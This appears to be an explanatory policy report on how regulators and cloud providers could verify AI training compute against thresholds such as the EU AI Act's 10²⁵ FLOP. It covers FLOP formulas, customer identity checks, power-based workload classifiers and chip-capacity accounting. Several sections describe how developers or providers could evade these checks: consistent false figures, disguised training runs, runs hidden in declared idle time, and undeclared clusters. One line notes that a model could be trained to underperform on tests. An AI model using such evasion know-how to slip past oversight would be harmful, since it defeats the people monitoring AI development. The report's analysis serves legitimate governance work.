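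The model may be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, judging by its size and chips. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, puts that model's training at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and running the larger model takes chip time that the small model's parameter count doesn't reflect. That could explain much of the gap, but an official who applied the tenfold rule mechanically would have opened an investigation.

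### What the total includes

#### Number formats

An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the verifier has to know which format the developer used. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit and 1.2 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. The European Commission counts all operations equally, so a developer that used 8-bit could halve the compute estimated from its hardware by declaring 16-bit. For runs that mix formats, Erben and colleagues would assume the shortest format throughout and accept that the result may be too high.

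They suggest lowering the constant from 6 to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters. They get this by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy. But an operation that uses less energy is still one operation, and the suggestion seems to conflict with their own advice to count every format equally.

#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on those that score well. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token used for training requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. The usual formula includes only the 6 from training, less than a quarter of the total.

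By Erben and colleagues' figures, counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program learned from games against itself, using about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it.

The hardware formula includes all of this work, but each phase needs its own utilisation figure because training chips may sit idle while other chips finish producing attempts.

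Synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written for training, raises the same problem, and the rules for counting it are disputed. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to produce the data if other developers could reuse them, though they concede that the Act's recital mentions this compute. The European Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible, and includes rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer close to the threshold could apparently reduce its total by publishing the data set.

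#### Continuous training and combined models

Some developers may stop training in separate runs and keep updating one model indefinitely. A model that starts at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives 5 × 10²³ more each month reaches the 10²⁵ threshold after four months, although no single update comes near it. The verifier therefore needs the model's whole training history. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify the authority when it commits to a schedule of updates that will cross the threshold.

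Combining finished models can change the total even more. If a developer joins ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the combined parameters, so the total is 10²⁶ FLOP if the ten were trained separately.

### What is public about models in 2026

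Outsiders can seldom do either calculation with real figures for the leading commercial models of 2026. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that, among makers of reasoning models, DeepSeek was the exception in sharing detailed information about its training. Most usable figures are for small open models. *UberWeb* lists twelve, trained with 1.8 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even the largest figure is about a sixth of the European threshold. The Beam report discloses its method, including its use of active parameters and the chip speed used to calculate its percentages.

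There was also little agreed guidance on how to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two earlier public sets of guidelines: the Commission's draft and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies.

### Energy and performance as a third estimate

A verifier can also estimate compute from electricity use. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 18.4 gigawatt-hours would supply about 26 million chip-hours, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B should have needed. The verifier then applies the hardware formula as before. The result is rough because processors, network equipment and cooling also use electricity, and Heim and colleagues warn that a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to the work it does. The EU AI Act also accepts an estimated energy figure, which adds no new evidence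 if the developer calculated it from its own chip-hours. A reading from the electricity company's meter would add new evidence.

Analysts can get a model's test scores without the developer's help. Since performance tends to improve with compute, they can use those scores to estimate how much compute the model's training took. Erben and colleagues would use these estimates to flag models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and perhaps to find models that nobody declared.

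Estimating training compute from a model's test scores can only raise suspicion about a declaration. Training methods improve, so an old curve relating scores to compute overstates the compute behind a new model. Scores on a single test are especially unreliable. In one experiment, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the tests.

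### Why consistent false figures pass

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, using 6,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Both formulas give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer instead declares 6.7 trillion tokens and 2,600 chips, and reduces the declared energy use in the same proportion. Both formulas now give 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with the declared energy use.

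The developer could also declare its chips truthfully, all 6,500 for the full 90 days, but put utilisation at 16%, which again gives 8 × 10²⁴. That is slightly below the usual range, but the developer could point to Beam's 18%. Or it could attribute the missing chip time to failed experiments, which the Commission does not count. Examining a copy of the finished model helps little, because it shows the number of parameters but not the number of tokens used in training.

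Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect such fraud, and that the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify compute use directly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no such independent technical check was in place in the jurisdictions it examined in 2026. In the first version of the fraud, a provider's bills would show that the chip count was false. In the second, the declared chip-hours are correct, so the verifier would need measurements from the machines to show that they had done more computation per chip-hour than the developer claimed.

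## Checking a customer's declared use against the provider's records

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use its bills and measurements to check a customer's declaration. The provider would identify the customer, work out how much the customer could have computed, classify the work and compare the result with the declaration. It would do this only for customers with enough chips to train a leading model.

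As an example, take a company that rents 8,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it will use them to run a chatbot.

### Identifying the customer and its owners

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the identity checks that banks make. The provider would first collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, and the names of its directors and board members. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and record their names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers. It would check all this against government registries at home and abroad, ask what the chips are for, and find out about anyone the customer sublets them to.

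Egan and Heim count someone as a beneficial owner if they hold a 25% stake or have substantial control by other means, a test much like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. If five investors each own 20% of the chatbot company, none meets the 25% threshold. The provider then has to look beyond the list of shareholdings to find out whether one of them controls the company in practice.

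Banks investigate their riskier customers more thoroughly, which they call enhanced due diligence. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer or its owners, and Heim and colleagues think providers may have to do the same when someone with plenty of money is trying to stay hidden. Egan and Heim list several warning signs that a provider could report to the government, including funding from an unclear source, large data transfers to or from a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. These inquiries are slow and expensive, but a provider has few customers of this size.

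Banking history also suggests that such rules achieve little until someone enforces them. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them.

One check at the start of a contract isn't enough, because customers can buy more chips later or change what they do with them. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a running total, so that a customer approaching the threshold goes through the identity check before crossing it. They also propose that providers repeat the assessment if a customer that declared it was running a model seems to be training one.

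### The data a provider holds

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more. They sort the information a provider holds or could hold into five categories.

| Data | What it can show | Do providers collect it now? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information: name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes | Much of it, easily |
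| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | The compute budget, and a first guess at the kind of work | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements: power draw, traffic between servers | How hard the cluster worked, and on what kind of task | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
| Server measurements: use of each chip's cores and memory bandwidth | The same, in more detail | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
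| The customer's code, data and training settings | What the customer actually did | No | Providers do not normally inspect it |

A customer can change a cluster's power draw only by changing the computation itself, so physical measurements are much better evidence than anything the customer enters. They don't identify the customer, however, so the provider still has to check identity separately.

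### From the bill to a compute budget

The provider can use the bill to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. 8,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their 16-bit peak speed, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues would multiply the peak figure by an assumed utilisation to get a more realistic one. At 40% utilisation, the 16-bit figure falls to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A skilled customer might achieve 50%, so this is an estimate rather than a maximum.

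The compute budget doesn't show how the customer divided it among tasks or whether any of the rented chips stood idle. A low budget is therefore much more informative than a high one. If the rented chips could not have performed 10²⁵ FLOP, the customer did not train a model above the European threshold on them, but the provider can't tell from a larger budget whether the customer trained one.

The network's layout can lower the most compute a single training run could have used, because chips that can't exchange data quickly can't easily work on the same run. If the 8,000 H100s sit in four separate clusters of 2,000, an ordinary run confined to one cluster could reach at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision.

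Measurements can further lower the upper bound on a customer's compute. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and the provider can measure how much data moves in and out of each chip's memory. If the counters show that the company's chips averaged 12% of peak speed, they performed about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That rules out a run above 10²⁵, so the provider doesn't need to check further. If they averaged 35%, the total is 2.2 × 10²⁵, and the provider has to find out what the company was doing. The provider could also use the counters to catch a developer that justified a low total by claiming 16% utilisation when its chips had achieved 40%.

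Some ways of reading the counters slow a task too much to be practical. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that one detailed debugging tool adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a task's running time. No paying customer would accept that, so a provider would have to use measurements that slow the task less.

Heim and colleagues would record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer might split a run among several providers.

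### How training differs from other work

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their share of the data, stop to exchange results, and begin again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of roughly one second, in which power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Such a run also exchanges little data with the outside world, since it serves no users. A chatbot, by contrast, receives requests at irregular intervals and sends answers out over the internet. Its servers add and remove requests at every step, so their power draw has no steady rhythm.

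A provider could write rules based on these differences or train a machine-learning classifier on measurements from workloads whose type it already knows.

#### The 95% result

Heim and colleagues support the idea with research on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs, including the power draw, temperature and memory use of each chip. Their best simple classifier was right 93% of the time using one minute of data from each job. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) summarised each full record instead and were right more than 95% of the time.

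Heim and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a provider would do as well. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than real customers' would be. They used few types and sizes of cluster. Even if a provider matched the researchers' accuracy, a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

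A more basic problem is that all of the labelled jobs were AI training jobs. The classifiers had to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training. A classifier could do this very well and still be unable to tell training from inference.

The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs ran on several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records. Weiss and colleagues split these records between training and test sets, and they do not describe keeping records from the same job together. If records from one job were in both sets, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the job.

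#### Experiments in 2026

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether AI training can be distinguished from other computing jobs, which is the question regulators care about. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and no job had data in both the classifier's training set and its test set.

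They also addressed the doubt about hardware by training the classifier on eight models of chip and testing it on the ninth, where it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work. A classifier trained on a single model of chip did much worse on some of the others, so a provider would want examples from many kinds of hardware. The doubt about size remains, because their largest jobs used eight chips, a thousandth of the number in the chatbot company's cluster.

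Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. A probe doesn't depend on the machine's own software. Whoever controls that software could forge the chip's readings or replay old ones, which matters most if the provider itself might misreport.

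Kimpson and colleagues studied a power meter for a whole facility. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. The meter needs only two readings a second. But all the data are simulated, and they built the inference part of the simulation themselves without checking it against real measurements. The method detects a regular rhythm, so inference done in large regular batches can also trigger it. It also doesn't determine how large a training run is, so the provider would still need the compute budget.

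All three teams also tried disguising training as something else. The disguises made training harder to detect, in some cases much harder, but most also made it less efficient. Those Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69%. The two that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' meter needed 93 to 267% more compute to train a small model equally well. If that holds for large models, which nobody has tested, a customer hiding a 10²⁵ FLOP run this way would need to rent enough chips for at least 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the extra chips would appear on its bill.

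#### Reinforcement learning

None of these experiments appears to have included reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own best attempts. This omission is serious because producing the attempts is inference and can take most of the compute (20 of every 26 operations in the earlier example). A classifier that labelled every minute correctly could therefore label most of them as inference, and the provider might then accept a false declaration that the customer was serving users.

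Traffic might expose the developer, since the attempts go to other chips in the cluster rather than to the public, but this is an untested guess. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Heim and colleagues also expect that providers will have to keep updating their classifiers as algorithms and chips change.

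### The false-alarm problem

Large reportable training runs are rare, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time can still flag mostly workloads that aren't reportable. Suppose providers classify 10,000 large workloads, of which 10 are reportable, and the classifier is 95% accurate for both kinds. It would flag 9 or 10 of the reportable workloads and 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged workloads would be reportable.

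Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9% of training and has a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, measured on 30-second stretches of work. If those rates applied to whole workloads, providers would flag about 306 innocent workloads along with the 10 real ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. The classifier also looks for training of any size, so flagging an honest customer who is training a small model would count as a correct detection in the experiment but a false alarm here.

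Calculating the compute budget before classifying workloads can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If the bills show that only 200 of the 10,000 workloads could have reached the threshold, the provider needs to classify only those. At 95% accuracy, it would then flag 9 or 10 reportable workloads and 9 or 10 that aren't reportable, few enough to investigate by hand.

Watching for longer can also help, if the provider combines the results properly. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a meter with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off about three times a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues instead add up the evidence over the day and raise an alarm only when the total is strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this gave three false alarms. The method assumes that errors in different periods are independent. This assumption fails when an honest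 customer's work resembles training, because the work will look suspicious in every period and more data will make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The provider can also adjust the classifier's threshold for flagging. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a sensitive setting that catches every run, and providers to prefer one that bothers fewer customers. If the law leaves the setting to providers, it will probably be closer to what they prefer.

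### Comparing the records with the declaration

Suppose the chatbot company's counters show 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its power draw rises and falls steadily about once a second, and almost no data leaves its cluster. That doesn't look like a chatbot's workload, so the provider should ask the company for an explanation before telling anyone else, as a bank would ask a customer about an odd transfer.

The company may have an innocent explanation for a mismatch between its declared use and the provider's records. For example, it might have been using its model to summarise a huge archive in regular batches, which takes steady computation and little contact with users. It could show the provider a contract with the archive's owner. If it has no good explanation, the provider refers the case to the regulator.

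When a customer declares training, the provider compares the declared size of the run with its records. If a developer declares ten small models to hide one large one, the provider can check whether the chips worked in ten separate groups or all exchanged data with one another for three months. Heim and colleagues add that before releasing chips for a run above the threshold, a provider could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. That would at least make it harder to start such a run openly and report it late.

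### The confidentiality objection

Developers regard their code, data and training methods as trade secrets, and providers attract customers by promising not to look at them. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly to any rule that seriously affected privacy, and compared this to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. Foreign customers may also fear that a government will use the scheme to access their data. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

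Physical measurements can reveal private information even when the provider sees no code or data. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the provider doesn't need to see either, which is the usual answer to privacy concerns. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from such measurements, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model distributed its tokens. A developer could reasonably object to a probe that takes ten million readings a second.

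The classifier doesn't need that much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it did almost as well with one reading in every 256. One reading a second, as in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, presumably reveals much less, but neither team measured how much an attacker could still learn.

Another answer is to keep the records with the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would learn nothing about most customers. This protects honest developers only if the provider investigates flagged workloads before reporting them. Otherwise, each of the 500 false alarms would lead to an unnecessary report. The authority also has to trust the provider's judgement about every unreported case.

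The authority could instead receive totals, such as each customer's chip-hours for the month, the average utilisation and the broad type of work. Totals leave out the second-by-second pattern that could reveal a model's design, and the authority could look for discrepancies itself. It would still have to keep the totals secret, because a rival could use them to estimate the size of a developer's next model.

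The most ambitious approach is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip runs the customer's code without letting the provider read it. The H100 already has such an area. In principle, the customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as that it did not train on a certain data set, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that confidential computing can still add substantial overhead, particularly to training on large amounts of data. Without such a proof, the technology makes verification harder, because the provider is technically unable to look at the customer's data even when there is a good reason to.

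### What stays hidden without code and data

Even a provider with good measurements and a reliable classifier can't tell what data a model was trained on. The revoked American order set a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a training run on DNA data could look much like one on ordinary text. The provider also can't confirm that a developer carried out a required safety evaluation, or what the result was. Heim and colleagues conclude that checking such details currently requires direct access to the customer's code or data.

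Some of what the provider's records don't show affects the compute total. A developer might run ten jobs of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, one after another, and declare ten small models. If each job started from the parameters that the last one produced, the developer trained one model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bills, power draw and network traffic could be nearly identical either way. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to examine the files that each job loaded when it began.

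## Comparing a provider's declared uses with the capacity it owns

All of these checks rely on an honest provider. A provider that wants to hide a training run, whether a customer's or its own, can leave it out of its reports, leaving no declaration to check. But the run still occupied chips for weeks or months. An authority can look for this undeclared chip time by adding up everything the provider declares and comparing the total with what its chips could have done.

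The sum is simplest in chip-hours:

chips owned × hours in the period = hours rented out + hours the provider used itself + hours idle or under repair

The rented hours come from the provider's bills. In-house use also counts, because Heim and colleagues treat a firm that supplies its own compute as a provider.

In Baker and colleagues' terms, this comparison can expose an undeclared use of a declared cluster but not an undeclared cluster, because an undeclared cluster's chips are missing from both totals. Someone hiding a run will choose whichever method the authority is worse at detecting, so careful metering of known clusters achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

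### A provider with 100,000 H100s

A provider with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose it declares 180 million rented to customers, 20 million used for its own models, and 16 million lost to idle time and repairs. These figures add up to its full capacity, but they could still be false. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so the provider could have fitted two such runs into the 16 million hours it declared as idle time and repairs. Electricity readings would help detect this, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

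The provider could also exaggerate how many hours a customer rented. The authority could detect this by checking an independent customer's invoice, but a developer that belongs to the provider would have no reason to object to the false figure.

So the authority also has to compare amounts of computation. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 90 days, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the authority assumes 40% and the declared uses add up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the declaration looks complete. But if the chips averaged 45%, they performed another 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for three undeclared runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

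An error of five percentage points is small compared with the range of utilisation that Baker and colleagues report, which runs from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software. To rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the authority would have to know the whole fleet's average utilisation to within 1.3 points. Meta found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, which at 40% utilisation is a difference of up to 0.8 points.

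| H100s owned | Compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation (FLOP) | Compute that a five-point error could hide (FLOP) | Hidden runs of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ | None |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | None within 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 38 |

For the smallest fleet, 500 H100s, the authority needs only the number of chips, because they could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days even at full speed on 8-bit numbers. With 10,000 chips, the error is too small to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days. But a developer could hide one by spreading it over about eight months, so the authority should carry unexplained compute over from one period to the next.

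With 100,000 chips, the balance can no longer rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It can still rule out one of 10²⁶ FLOP, because hiding a run that large would require an error of 13 percentage points.

### Reducing the error

Assuming that everyone used the chips efficiently leaves less room for hidden runs. Suppose the declared uses add up to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that work needs about 189 million chip-hours. The fleet had 216 million, so 27 million are unexplained. But an honest provider whose customers managed only 35% utilisation would have the same gap. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on the best rate achievable in practice and offer technical help to firms that fall short of it. They concede that between rival states such help would amount to technology transfer.

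The authority could instead estimate the amount of computation from power readings, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy. This efficiency varies with the type of calculation, memory traffic, and temperature, so the same reading can correspond to different amounts of computation.

Baker and colleagues show how a provider could hide work by misreporting which server ran which job. Suppose that in an hour, server X can do either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, while server Y can do either 200 units of A or 100 units of B. The provider claims that it ran A on X and B on Y for an hour, completing 200 units in total. It actually ran B on X and A on Y, completing 400 units, so 200 of them could be undeclared work. The remedy is to reject any account that assigns each job to the server that is worse at it.

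More detailed metering narrows the range but costs more. A few ordinary electricity meters cover a whole data centre. With eight chips per server, metering every server in the example would take 12,500 meters. Metering individual chips might require a new server design.

Even perfect meters would not reveal a false label, which is one reason to re-run random samples of declared work.

### Counting the chips without asking the provider

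All of this assumes that the declared number of chips is correct. If the provider owns 120,000 chips and declares 100,000, its declared uses can match the declared fleet while the 20,000 undeclared chips perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The authority therefore needs other evidence of how many chips the provider owns. The cost ratings below are rough.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Cost | Availability in December 2026 |
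|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' and distributors' sales records | Good for the first buyer, worse after resale | Low, since sellers keep them anyway | Mostly in private hands; some new shipments appear in US monthly reports |
| Import and export records | Good for declared shipments; smuggling escapes them | Low | Patchy; Malaysia does not know who its importers are |
| Registry of chips by serial number, owner and place | High, if inspectors check samples | High at first, because officials must trace chips already sold | Malaysia wants to start one |
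| Provider's declaration of its clusters | Depends on the provider's honesty | Low | The US duty lapsed in January 2025 |
| Electricity use | Rough | Low for a site, high for single chips | Utilities have site totals; an authority needs access to them |
| Site inspections | High for the rooms inspectors enter | High | Only with a right of entry |
| Satellite images | Good for finding sites above about 10 megawatts; no chip count | Low per site | Yes, including public images |

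#### Sales and import records

Chip sales records are a natural starting point for estimating how much capacity a provider owns, because few companies make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of these records from manufacturers and distributors. It argues that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

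*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked just for the largest sites. So an authority might learn that a provider bought 120,000 chips and still not know where 20,000 of them are.

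Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would build up such records. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced it as a coming law on 12 November 2026. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), published the same day, describes the law only as under consideration.

The planned duty has since narrowed to cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers.

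Import figures can also overstate what a country has installed. Johari said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced US AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Officials could in principle subtract these exports from imports, but they would miss chips smuggled out without a permit.

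Who has to report also matters. In a colocation centre, the operator supplies the building and power, and tenants bring their own chips. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post notes that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. If only the operator has to report, its report could be honest but nearly useless.

#### Electricity use

Electricity use is an independent but rough check on the chip count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts, apparently based on the same Nvidia data sheet. A site that draws 130 megawatts would hold 100,000 H100s by the first estimate and 130,000 by the second. The extra 30,000 could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

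The computing capacity inferred from a provider's power use also depends on the chip model. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts. Since a B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, a provider that declared H100s but ran B200s could get roughly 60% more computing capacity from the same chip power. Tom's Hardware concludes that Malaysia would need physical audits or a way to track individual chips, and notes that the minister did not say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

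The authority should also use metered consumption, because a data centre may reserve far more power than it uses. W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026) reports that this gap is so large in Malaysia that the country now expects data centres to use 85% of the maximum demand they declare.

#### Registries and inspections

With a registry, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 2,000 of 100,000 registered chips had gone elsewhere, inspectors who checked 150 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. They should also have each sampled server run a short task, to catch non-working replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

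Sampling the registry can find missing chips but not unregistered ones, so inspectors also have to look for unlisted rooms, power cables that bypass the meters, and generators. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

Providers may object to revealing where their chips are. Baker and colleagues consider chip locations much less sensitive than how customers use the chips, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

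### Clusters that nobody has declared

A separate cluster in a building the authority doesn't know about is harder to find. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a specific company. It attributed 1.1 million of them to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the imaginary provider's fleet, so it offers little reassurance.

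Analysts can identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the cooling towers or large chillers it needs look out of place next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

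About 3,300 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in 90 days. A cluster could therefore be large enough to cross that threshold but too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s with full confidence if the owner also tries to hide the site, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal.

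A developer might also combine a small hidden cluster with some undeclared time on a known one. Baker and colleagues would allow for this by setting the limit for each check at half the real threshold. For the European threshold, the authority would look for undeclared uses of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in known clusters, and for hidden clusters that could perform as many.

### What employees know

A hidden cluster needs builders, electricians, accountants, and suppliers of chips and power equipment. Misusing a known cluster involves fewer people, but the technicians who run it may well notice. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblowers useful against every kind of false declaration.

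An employee could help expose a false declaration without knowing that anything illegal happened. For example, if the provider declared that a hall of 12,500 chips stood idle in March, a technician who spent that month replacing overheated parts there could tell the authority that this was false. But the authority would first have to show the technician the relevant part of the declaration.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. The rewards are 10 to 30% of the fines, so the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. Rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when independent evidence confirms a tip.

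Employees' fear of retaliation is another problem. Where an employer might watch its staff, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit the verifier's office for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out. None of this helps much if the employer gives the work to a small, loyal group. Automation may also reduce the number of people who have to know about the work.

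### What an authority does about a gap

If the authority finds the gap of 27 million chip-hours described above, it should first ask the provider to explain it, because many innocent explanations are possible. New chips may have been waiting for installation, a customer may have rented servers and hardly used them, or the software may have been inefficient.

The gap between the provider's declared uses and its capacity equals 12,500 chips working for the whole 90 days. If the provider's answer doesn't explain the gap, the authority can request finer records, such as invoices and power readings for each row of servers. Inefficiency is the likely cause if the gap is spread thinly across hundreds of customers. A hall that drew full power for three months but appears on no customer's invoice would need much more explanation.

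The next step is to inspect that hall, interview its staff and check more serial numbers. As a last resort, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier read the code, although this gives up the confidentiality the scheme otherwise protects. The authority would need a legal right to take each of these steps, but the European Commission's current powers apply to developers.

The authority must also work out whether the provider or a customer is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the problem. A provider should notice misuse of its own machines before an outsider does, so its silence could suggest that it was involved. This inference seems too harsh on a provider whose customer disguised the work well.

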